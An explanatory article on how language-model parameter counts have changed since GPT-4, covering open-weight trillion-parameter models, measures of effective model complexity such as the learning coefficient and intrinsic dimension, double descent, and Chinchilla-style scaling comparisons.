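If parameter counts had kept growing at the pace from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the largest models would have had about 8 trillion parameters by December 2024. In the article from that month, Erdil argued that they had become smaller instead. At the time, the best open-weight models on a combined index of benchmarks were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B. Both are dense and did better than the original GPT-4. For closed models, Erdil relied on the estimates of GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sizes based on their speed and price.

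Open-weight models are solid evidence that a much smaller model could beat GPT-4, but they don't show whether OpenAI's own models shrank. That depends on size estimates, which vary widely. GPT-4o is an eighth the size of GPT-4 by Erdil's method and more than half its size by Li's. These estimates support a decrease better than they support the "order of magnitude" in Erdil's summary.

Erdil gives four causes, of which demand is probably the most important. Before ChatGPT, developers wanted the best model for a given amount of training compute. Once millions of people were using the models, the cost of running them mattered more, and it became cheaper overall to train a smaller model on more data than is optimal under the scaling laws. Meta did this with Llama 3 70B, which is the same size as Llama 2 70B but took far more training compute. Developers also used distillation, in which a small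 model is trained to imitate a large one. Erdil thinks both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were made this way.

Another cause is the switch from Kaplan's scaling law to Hoffmann's, which favors smaller models. The switch could happen only once, and it is hard to say how much of it was still to come when GPT-4 was released, because Hoffmann's study had come out a year earlier.

The third is reasoning. A model that writes ten hidden tokens for every token the user sees has to be fast and cheap per token, which favors a small model. The last is synthetic data. When a developer uses a model to generate training text, generating each token takes compute before training starts, so total compute can rise while the model size and the number of training tokens stay the same.

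Since only some of these pressures could keep growing, Erdil didn't expect models to go on shrinking, and made two forecasts:

- There was about an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models, expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4.
- There was about a 60 percent chance that the largest models would then grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

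The first looks right, though nobody can confirm it. xAI's chief executive has said that the base model of Grok-3, from early 2025, has 3 trillion parameters. Li estimates about 3 trillion for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2 trillion for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The intervals around Li's estimates are wide enough that either model could have fewer than 1.8 trillion. On Li's own scale, the two models are three to five times as large as GPT-4.

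The second forecast runs until 2028. Tenfold growth from Grok-3 would mean 30 trillion parameters, and no current estimate comes close. The upper end of Li's interval for GPT-5.5 is 15 trillion. TechInsights (2026), an analyst firm, mentions an estimate of 10 trillion for Claude Mythos 5 without explaining it, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed any number. So the forecast still holds, with about a year and a half left.

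Erdil also guessed that most customers would choose models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters over much larger ones. A 100-trillion-parameter model could run on 2024 hardware, but it would cost around $3,000 per million output tokens, and the same money could pay for a smaller model to reason for longer. Every model size published since then is consistent with this guess, although Erdil called it speculation.

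### Open-weight models since 2025

These open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more:

| Model | Developer | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | first half of 2026 | 1.6 trillion | – |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | October 2026 | 1 trillion | – |
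| MiniMax M4 | MiniMax | December 2026 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion |

The figures for K2 come from TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shared the largest total parameter count in China, 1.6 trillion, until K3, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported on July 28 that Moonshot AI had published K3's weights the day before. The source for Mistral Large 4 is Stanciuc (2026), *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

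MiniMax M4 doesn't quite belong in the table yet. MiniMax launched it on December 3 and hopes to publish the weights within a few weeks, after safety reviews, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). M4 has 2.7 trillion parameters, more than six times the 428 billion of M3, the company's previous top model, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax plans to open-source a 2.7 trillion parameter model*.

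From K2 to K3, total parameters grew 2.8-fold in a year, doubling every 8 months, while active parameters doubled every 7 months. If the line ends with M4 instead of K3, the doubling time is 12 months for total parameters and 16 for active ones. The estimate therefore ranges from 7 to 16 months depending on which parameters are counted and which model ends the line, even though K3 and M4 were released less than five months apart.

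Over a longer period, the choice between total and active parameters can even reverse the trend. Among dense models, GPT-3 used 175 billion parameters for every token in 2020, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 405 billion in 2024. K3, the largest model in the table, uses only 104 billion per token. Since Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight models have grown about sevenfold in total parameters but shrunk to about a quarter in active parameters. Villalobos and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in 2022, when a few early mixture-of-experts models from Google made the models above the gap seem to be getting smaller, although the line for language models was flat without them.

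Errors can also enter when the data is collected. In October 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro; plans full model weights release* describes as a 3-trillion-parameter model. The company calls it "3T-class" and an upgraded version of K3 with more training after the first stage, so the 3 trillion is probably K3's 2.8 trillion rounded up. Entering it as a new, larger model would record growth that didn't happen. Mistranslation can cause larger errors. Infobae's *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA, diseñada para aprovechar los chips* (2026) gives M4 "2,74 billones" of parameters. A Spanish *billón* is a trillion, so reading it as a billion makes the model a thousand times too small.

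The analyst firm Omdia found much slower growth than any of these. Its data show that the parameter counts of frontier models grew more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021 but have grown by only about 5 percent a year since then, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026). At that rate, doubling takes about 14 years.

That figure is easier to understand with a different starting point. Google's Switch-C, a mixture-of-experts research model, already had 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021. Growth from Switch-C to DeepSeek V4 Pro is zero, and growth from Switch-C to K3 is about 11 percent a year. Measured from GPT-3, which came out eight months before Switch-C, growth to K3 is 57 percent a year, or a doubling every 18 or 19 months. Omdia's 5 percent is therefore plausible if the sample includes early sparse models. But most of those were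 experiments that few people used, so a line from Switch-C to K3 compares a research demonstration with a commercial product.

Omdia's Alexander Harrowell attributes much of the slowdown to agents, which get better results by using tools instead of relying on a larger model. Agents may well explain some of the recent slowdown, but not its start in 2021, before they were in wide use.

Most people who download models never use one with a trillion parameters. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analyzed downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, between June 2020 and August 2025. The average downloaded model was 17 times as large in 2025 as in 2020, a doubling about every 15 months. Until late 2022 the average was 217 million parameters, so it has probably risen to a few billion. These sizes are rough, because fewer than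 a quarter of the models came with a parameter count. Longpre and colleagues estimated the count for nearly all the others from file size. Quantized models, which have smaller files, became five times as common over the period, so the real growth may be somewhat higher.

### What the missing models do to the line

Reported parameter counts of notable models have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped reporting theirs over the same period, and the index concludes that the flat line probably understates real growth. If Li's estimates for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are roughly right, the top of the chart should be at least three times as high.

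The companies that stopped disclosing model sizes are the ones that spend the most on training, so the missing sizes are concentrated among models that are probably the largest. These gaps distort the trend more than random ones would. Adding more small open models to the data won't fix this, but will make the wrong slope look more precise.

Filling the gaps with estimates adds a different error. Epoch AI grades the entries in its database by confidence. According to Our World in Data, a "confident" entry should be within a factor of 3 of the true value 90% of the time, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Each entry has one grade, based on the least certain of its size, data and compute figures, so a parameter count can be more certain than its grade indicates.

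An error in an estimated model size affects the slope less when the trend covers more years. If the last point on a two-point line is off by a factor of 3, or about half an order of magnitude, the slope is off by about 0.25 orders of magnitude a year over two years, but only 0.05 over ten. With many models, independent errors tend to average out, but shared errors don't. A shared error is most likely when all the older sizes come from published configurations and all the recent ones from a single estimation method. Fitting the line with and without the estimates is a quick way to check how much the trend depends on them.

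### Training compute kept growing

Training compute shows no such break. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated in November. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. For notable models of all kinds, Epoch AI estimates growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Outsiders can often estimate compute without knowing a model's size, so secrecy affects this trend less, though it also relies on many estimates.

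The two trends are linked by C = 6ND, so on a log scale the growth of compute is the growth of active parameters plus the growth of training tokens. If developers had followed Hoffmann's rule and split the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, a fivefold yearly increase in compute would have meant 2.2 times as many parameters each year. Starting from 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, that gives about 22 trillion by April 2026, above the upper end of Li's interval for GPT-5.5. The calculation is crude, because the rule is about dense models and GPT-4 is probably a mixture of experts, but it is consistent with Erdil's view that developers have been putting more of their compute into things other than size.

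More training data alone can't have used all the additional compute, however. Epoch AI calculates that the compute trend among the five most compute-intensive models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the same increase would give 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A model with K3's 104 billion active parameters would have to process about 5,000 trillion tokens to use that much compute. The 36 trillion tokens in the European Commission's example are less than a hundredth of that. The most expensive closed models therefore probably have many more active parameters than K3, or much of their compute goes to reinforcement learning and other work that 6ND doesn't include when D covers only the training text.

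## How to measure the complexity a trained model uses

A parameter count gives a model's size, but not how much freedom the model has to fit data. A classifier with a single parameter θ shows how far apart the two can be. It takes a number x and answers +1 if sin(θx) is positive and −1 if not. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, credits the example to E. Levin and J. S. Denker and explains how to make it fit any labels at all, as long as the points are at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. Start with 1. Add 10 if the first point should get −1, 100 if the second should, 1,000 if the third should, and multiply the sum by π. The labels −1, +1, −1 give θ = 1,011π:

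| x | θx | Angle without full turns | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101.1π | 1.1π | −1 |
| 0.01 | 10.11π | 0.11π | +1 |
| 0.001 | 1.011π | 1.011π | −1 |

The VC dimension of a family of classifiers, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of suitably placed points that the family can label in every possible way. It is three for straight lines in a plane and n + 1 for linear classifiers with n inputs, which is also their number of parameters. The two numbers can differ for other families, such as the sine classifier, whose VC dimension is infinite.

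The points must be suitably placed. For example, no θ gives the labels +1, +1, −1, +1 to the points 1, 2, 3 and 4. Let δ be the angle at the first point, modulo 2π. The first two labels require δ to be less than π/2, and the third requires it to be more than π/3. The angle at the fourth point is then between 4π/3 and 2π, where the sine is negative, so the fourth label can't be +1.

The infinite VC dimension also requires infinite precision, because θ needs another digit for every point. A 16-bit θ can take only 65,536 values, so it can label at most 16 points in every possible way. By the same argument, a two-class classifier with N 16-bit parameters has a VC dimension of at most 16N.

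VC dimension is useful because it limits how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on its training data. With probability 1 − η, the error rate rises by at most

√((h × (ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)) / n)

where h is the VC dimension and n the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and η = 0.05, this exceeds 1 once h is above about 3,700. An error rate can't be higher than 1, so from there on the bound is empty. It is empty for modern deep networks too, according to Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*.

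A classifier can have a high VC dimension and still work well. The nearest-neighbor method, which gives each new point the label of the closest training example, often does, even though its VC dimension is infinite. VC dimension describes what a whole family of classifiers could fit. The other measures below try to capture effective complexity, meaning how much of that capacity the trained model uses.

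### Two parameters that do the work of one

In the model y = abx, by contrast, the second parameter adds no freedom, because only the product ab affects the output. The model computes y = 6x with a = 2 and b = 3, and also with a = 1 and b = 6. Data can therefore determine ab, but not a and b separately.

In every layer of a real network, different parameter values can produce the same outputs. For example, if the nonlinear function between two layers replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

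### Effective dimensionality

One way to discount such parameters is to look at the curvature of the loss. Starting from the trained parameters, the loss rises steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. The curvatures μ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, apply a formula that David MacKay used for neural networks in 1992:

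Effective dimensionality = sum of μ / (μ + α) over all directions

A direction counts as almost one parameter if its curvature is far above α, and as almost none if it is far below. With curvatures of 100, 10, 1 and 0.01 and α = 1, the sum is 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.50 + 0.01, so the model uses about 2.4 of its 4 parameters. This count depends heavily on α. For the same model, it is about 1.5 with α = 10 and about 3.5 with α = 0.01.

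For y = abx, suppose the loss is (ab − 6)². At a = 2 and b = 3, the curvatures are 26 and 0. With α = 1, the effective dimensionality is 0.96, close to the correct value of 1. At a = 1 and b = 6, the curvatures are 74 and 0. With α = 26, the effective dimensionality is 0.50 at the first setting and 0.74 at the second, although both compute the same function. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and compare only models parameterized in the same way.

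The curvatures are also hard to compute, because the Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries. The Lanczos method finds the largest curvatures without building the whole matrix, and Maddox and colleagues leave out the rest because most are close to zero. Leaving them out is less safe in a very large model, where a million curvatures of 0.01 would together add 9,900 to the effective dimensionality at α = 1.

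(*Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021) uses nearly the same name for two different quantities. The local effective dimension describes the surroundings of one trained model, while the global effective dimension covers the whole parameter space and is hard to calculate directly for large models.)

### Intrinsic dimension

Chunyuan Li and colleagues took an experimental approach in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018). They keep all D parameters of a network tied to a much shorter list of d numbers:

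θ = θ₀ + Pv

Here θ₀ holds the D starting values, P is a fixed random matrix, and training changes only the d numbers in v. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which the network solves the task, found by repeating the training with larger and larger d.

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) defines intrinsic dimension as the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set of solutions. The model y = abx has two parameters, and its solutions form the curve ab = 6, which has one dimension, so the intrinsic dimension is 2 − 1 = 1. The experiment would usually give the same number, because a random line through the plane will probably cross the curve, while a random point almost certainly won't be on it.

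Training a large language model from scratch dozens of times would be too expensive, so researchers have mostly applied the method to fine-tuning. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with more than 300 million parameters, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Training just 200 numbers achieved 90 percent of the performance of training all the parameters. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers after the same amount of pretraining, so this measure tends to rank them in the opposite order from a count of total parameters.

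In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, to solve school math problems from the GSM8K test. Each trained number sets the size of a fixed, random change to some of the model's large matrices. An adapter with 196 numbers has one for each matrix it changes, while an adapter with 13 has one for each group of about 16 matrices. With the 13-number adapter, which takes up 26 bytes, the model solved 91 percent of the problems.

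How much of that is improvement is less clear. The text puts the untrained model at 76 percent, which would make the gain 15 points. The results table, which takes its baselines from another team's paper, lists 88.2 percent for this model and 76.0 percent for a smaller one with 3 billion parameters. From 88.2 percent, the gain is only about 3 points. The average over six math tests, in the same table, is better evidence because it leaves more room for improvement:

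| Trained numbers | Average score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | – |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 55.2 | 100% |

The result also depends on the training method. The 91 percent came from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and is rewarded for correct answers. Training the model to imitate written solutions gave 83 percent with 13 numbers and 84 percent with 120, while reinforcement learning with 120 gave 95 percent. Morris and colleagues suspect that imitation forces the adapter to store irrelevant details of the solutions, whereas a reward carries at most one bit per attempt. They also note that the Qwen models' pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would leave less to learn.

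The model still uses its other 7.6 billion parameters to do math. The 13 measure how small a change is enough to bring out an ability that the model mostly has already. An intrinsic dimension from fine-tuning therefore depends on the model, the task and the training method. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unclear how this dimension relates to the complexity of the whole model.

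### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models like y = abx, where many parameter settings compute the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by asking how much room there is around the trained parameters. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume usually follows

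V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the coefficient. (In some models, the volume also has a logarithmic factor.) If the data determine all d parameters, λ = d/2. A lower λ means that more settings work equally well, so the model is simpler.

For y = abx with the loss (ab − 6)², a setting has a loss below ε if ab is between 6 − √ε and 6 + √ε. These settings form a thin strip along the curve ab = 6, with a width proportional to √ε. So λ = 1/2, the same as for a model with one parameter. This holds everywhere on the curve, including at the two settings that had different effective dimensionalities. Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, reversible changes in how a model is written down leave λ unchanged.

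The coefficient can also distinguish kinds of flatness. Lau and colleagues compare the loss w₁² + w₂², which has λ = 1, with the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which has λ = 1/4. If ε becomes 16 times smaller, the area of good settings also becomes 16 times smaller for the first loss, but only halves for the second.

Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a space with billions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues use an estimate:

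λ ≈ (n / ln n) × (average loss nearby − loss at the trained parameters)

where n is the number of data samples. To get the average, a program wanders away from the trained parameters in small random steps. At each step, the gradient of the loss pulls it toward better settings, and another force pulls it back toward its starting point. With a million samples, an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives λ ≈ 72.

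Lau and colleagues checked the estimates on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true value is known from theory. They then trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with various settings, keeping the parameter count the same. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower coefficients and better test accuracy, even though most of the runs ended with a training loss close to zero.

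The estimate is less reliable in language models because it depends on how far the program moves the weights from their trained values. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) examines this problem in Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. With the usual settings, the program changed each weight by several times the weight's own size, so the model no longer made the same predictions. A strong enough pull toward the trained values prevented this, but the estimate then reflected little besides the pull.

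Ji and colleagues also show that if the loss is exactly quadratic, the estimate equals half the effective dimensionality, with an α that depends on the sampling settings. For the four curvatures above and α = 1, the estimate would be 1.2. This relation can fail only where the loss isn't quadratic, or where the program has left the region in which the model behaves the same.

Ji and colleagues tested whether this kind of geometry is related to what a model computes, using a task with a known solution, matching nested brackets. They removed parts of Pythia-1B one at a time to see which ones the task depended on, and repeated this at 154 points during training. When a part became more important to the task, its total curvature tended to rise, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend common to the whole model, so total curvature is only weak evidence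 about any particular part.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes an alternative that needs less compute. It estimates the volume itself from a few samples instead of a long random walk.

### Description length

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a dataset and can first transmit a model that predicts it. A better model lets the sender encode the data in fewer bits, but sending the model also takes bits. One measure of the model's complexity is the number of bits needed to describe it precisely enough to predict the data.

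Urdshals and colleagues prove that, with n data points, this number of bits is λ log n plus smaller terms, where λ is the learning coefficient. With a million data points, y = abx needs about ½ × 20 = 10 bits, while y = a + bx, in which the data determine both parameters, needs about 20. The proof assumes that the model can reproduce the true distribution of the data exactly, which no language model can do.

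In practice, one can measure the complexity a trained model uses by compressing it until its loss rises past a set limit. Urdshals and colleagues rounded every parameter of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to a limited set of evenly spaced values, and looked for the smallest set that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. As training went on, the models needed more values and so became harder to compress, even though their parameter counts stayed the same. Their estimated learning coefficients rose too, and over much of training the relationship between the two measures was almost perfectly linear (R² = 0.98).

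The agreement is useful because rounding and random walks are very different procedures. But the fit leaves out some checkpoints, and a rise of 0.5 in the loss is large. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, this rise means the model gives the correct next token about 40 percent less probability on average. Urdshals and colleagues report similar results for other tolerances. They also warn that the estimated coefficients are sensitive to the sampling settings and probably differ from the true ones.

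Any compression method gives only an upper limit on description length, since a better method might find a shorter description. The limit also depends on how much the tester allows compression to degrade the model.

### Double descent

In textbook statistics, a model's error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as the model gets more parameters. The error first falls as the model captures more of the pattern, then rises as it starts to fit the noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a different curve, which they called double descent. After the initial fall, the error rises until the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly, then falls again as more are added. They found this curve in decision trees, boosting and linear regression as well as neural networks. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues then found it when they widened modern image networks.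 If the number of parameters measures complexity, the most complex models seem to generalize best.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, repeated the experiments of Belkin and colleagues that didn't involve neural networks. They got the same curves, but found that the way of adding parameters had changed partway along the horizontal axis:

| Method | First way of adding parameters | Second way |
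|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | More leaves in one tree | More trees, with their answers averaged |
| Boosting | More rounds of correcting earlier errors | More boosted models, with their answers averaged |
| Linear regression | More fitted coefficients | More features to combine before fitting |

A single tree can't grow any further once it has a leaf for every training example, or earlier if each leaf already contains examples of only one class. To add more parameters, Belkin and colleagues had to add trees. Averaging trees is a standard way to reduce errors, so it isn't surprising that the error fell.

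The switch is harder to see in linear regression. With 10,000 training images and 15,000 features, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and the standard choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares. Curth and colleagues prove that this choice is equivalent to first combining the 15,000 features into 10,000 new ones, without looking at the labels, and then fitting 10,000 coefficients. Features beyond the 10,000th improve the combinations but don't increase the number of coefficients fitted to the labels.

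The best evidence for this explanation is that Curth and colleagues could move the peak. When they switched to the second way earlier, the peak came earlier or disappeared. In linear regression, they produced several peaks by switching back and forth. When they used only one of the two ways, the error either followed a U-shaped curve or fell and leveled off.

They also propose an effective number of parameters for these methods. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. To calculate the effective number, one squares the weights, adds them up, averages the result over new inputs, and multiplies by the number of training examples. If a method averages the labels of the 5 nearest of 10,000 examples, each weight is 1/5, the squares add up to 1/5, and the method has 2,000 effective parameters. With 50 neighbors it has 200. The effective number of parameters stops increasing at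 the switch, and plotting the error against it gives a U again.

Curth and colleagues say they haven't explained double descent in deep networks, where making a network wider involves no obvious switch. Maddox and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They reproduced double descent with ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the training images, making them wider still lowered both the effective dimensionality and the test loss. But Curth and colleagues note that effective dimensionality doesn't fall in linear regression once there are more parameters than examples, so it can't explain the second descent there. The two explanations cover different models and use different measures, but in both the problem is the parameter count on the horizontal axis, and not necessarily the old U-shaped curve.

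### Do simpler solutions do better on new data?

The largest comparison of measures like these is a 2020 study by Yiding Jiang and colleagues. Flatness measures did well in it. These are based on how much random noise one can add to a network's parameters before its performance suffers. They are closely related to effective dimensionality and the learning coefficient, which also depend on how the loss responds to small changes. Maddox and colleagues tested large image networks and found that effective dimensionality tracked performance better than a flatness measure of this type, but only among networks that fit their training data well.

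Sterkenburg and colleagues object to treating such correlations as an explanation. Theorems in the classical theory link a simple family of models to good performance on new data. They argue that no such theorem exists for the simplicity of an individual trained model, and that calling a property "simplicity" makes an assumption look like an established principle.

The learning coefficient, λ, is a partial exception because a theorem relates it to error. In Bayesian learning, which averages over all parameter settings according to how well they fit the data, the error from having limited data is about λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. But ordinary training settles on a single set of parameters, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to the models people use. A low value on any of these measures is therefore reason to expect better performance only in the kinds of models where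 researchers have observed the connection.

### What is feasible for the largest models

All of these measures of trained models require access to the parameters, so outsiders can't compute them for closed models. For a developer, or for anyone with enough hardware and an open-weight model of a trillion parameters or more, the situation is as follows:

| Measure | What one has to compute | Feasible at frontier size? |
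|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | An upper limit, from the architecture | Yes, but the limit is too high to be useful |
| Effective dimensionality | The curvatures of the loss | Only for the largest curvatures |
| Intrinsic dimension, from scratch | Many complete training runs | No |
| Intrinsic dimension, fine-tuning | Many short training runs | Yes, for one task at a time |
| Local learning coefficient | The average loss over many nearby settings | Not shown; the largest models Ji and colleagues list have 6.9 and 9 billion parameters |
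| Description length | The loss at several levels of compression | Yes, as an upper limit |

Compression is the most practical measure, since developers already quantize their models to save memory. If Kimi K3 still worked well at 4 bits per parameter, for example, its 2.8 trillion parameters would fit in 1.4 terabytes. Its description length would then be at most 1.4 terabytes plus the size of the program needed to run it.

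However, if every model is tested at the same precision, the limit ranks models exactly as the parameter count does. At 4 bits per parameter, for example, it is always four times the parameter count. To learn more than the parameter count shows, the tester has to find the lowest precision each model tolerates, using the same compression method, test data and permitted rise in loss for every model.

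## How much capability a parameter buys

On a set of questions about world knowledge, the version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scores 63.6 percent and the one with 7 billion scores 48.9 percent. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) warn in *Physics of Language Models* that a test score isn't proportional to the amount a model knows, so these results don't show that a model with ten times the parameters has 1.3 times the knowledge. Comparisons across developers are even harder to interpret, because if Llama 2 70B beats Mistral 7B, the cause could be its size, its architecture or its training data.

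A fair comparison has to hold something besides the architecture fixed, and that choice determines what the comparison can show:

| Held fixed | What the comparison shows | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | What extra parameters add | The larger model takes more compute |
| Training compute | Whether to spend compute on parameters or on data | The larger model sees less text |
| Release date | How size relates to performance at one stage of the field | Data, compute and developer |

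One can also compare models of the same size from different dates, which shows how much more capability developers now get from a given number of parameters.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) made the best-known comparison of model sizes at fixed compute in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. In one of their three methods, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets. At every budget, the loss followed a U-shaped curve as model size increased. The smallest models had too few parameters, and the largest used up the compute before they were trained on enough text. The bottom of the curve gave the best size for that budget.

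The largest of the nine budgets was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model at the time, had taken almost 200 times as much. Extrapolating that far, Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on four times the data, would outperform it. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, to test the prediction. The table also includes Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest dense model they compared with Chinchilla.

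| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute by 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent, more than 7 points above Gopher. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tasks, with less than a seventh of the parameters and about two thirds of the compute.

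The reason is easiest to see in the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results:

Loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since text can't be predicted completely. The other two terms are the penalties for having limited parameters N and training tokens D. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. With these, Gopher's penalties are 0.05 for size and 0.25 for data, while Chinchilla's are 0.08 and 0.16. Gopher therefore had much more to gain from additional text than from additional parameters. Chinchilla also used 17 percent more compute, but training Gopher on enough extra text to match that would have closed only about a fifth of the gap in loss.

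The experiment shows that a model with 70 billion parameters performed better than one with 280 billion at this budget. It does not show that 70 billion was the best size, and the fitted formula predicted a best size of 40 billion.

### Training past the optimum

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. It ignores what the model costs to run. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter. This took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Chinchilla, and yet the formula gives it a slightly higher loss, 1.95 against 1.94. (The real losses aren't comparable, because the two models had different training data.)

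Llama 3 8B needs about 16 billion operations per token in use, compared with 140 billion for Chinchilla. Its extra training is inefficient by Chinchilla's standard, which counts only training compute, but the savings in use make up for it after about a trillion tokens. A popular model can process that many quickly. Developers now routinely train small models for longer to save compute in use, often with distillation as well.

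Computation at answer time also makes the comparison harder. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses its parameters thousands of times more than one that answers in a single word. The same model can therefore score differently depending on how much it reasons, so a fair comparison has to include the amount of reasoning allowed. The benefit of reasoning depends on the task. When Li compared 30 models with and without written-out reasoning on the test of obscure facts, reasoning raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on average and did not help with the most obscure facts. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored.

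### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to put a number on how much more developers now get out of each parameter. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective size / actual size

where the effective size is the number of parameters that a reference model would need for the same test scores. A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

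Xiao and colleagues estimated the effective size in two steps, because nobody had trained reference models of every size. They first trained six small models, with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, and fitted a formula like Hoffmann's that predicts the loss on correct test answers from model size and the amount of training data. Models this small mostly guess at random on the tests, so the team used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve that predicts test scores from loss. Running both steps backward converts a test score into a loss and the loss into a size, assuming the reference model was trained on a trillion tokens.

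They applied this to 29 open-weight models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3 the following year. A line through the densest models at each date gave a doubling time of about 3.3 months. The journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, a model could match one from a year earlier that was about 11 times its size.

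Small models have improved a great deal, but the rate is less certain than it looks. The largest reference model had 0.8 billion parameters and at most 50 billion training tokens. To give Gemma-2-9B a density of 3, the formula must predict the performance of a reference model with 27 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, 33 times the size and 20 times the data. Benjamin and Lawrence, who replicated Li's work, also object to the tiny reference models and to missing controls. They accuse Xiao and colleagues of statistical tricks but don't say which ones. Several members of Xiao's team work for ModelBest, which developed MiniCPM, one of the densest models in the study. The reference models were also trained on MiniCPM's training data.

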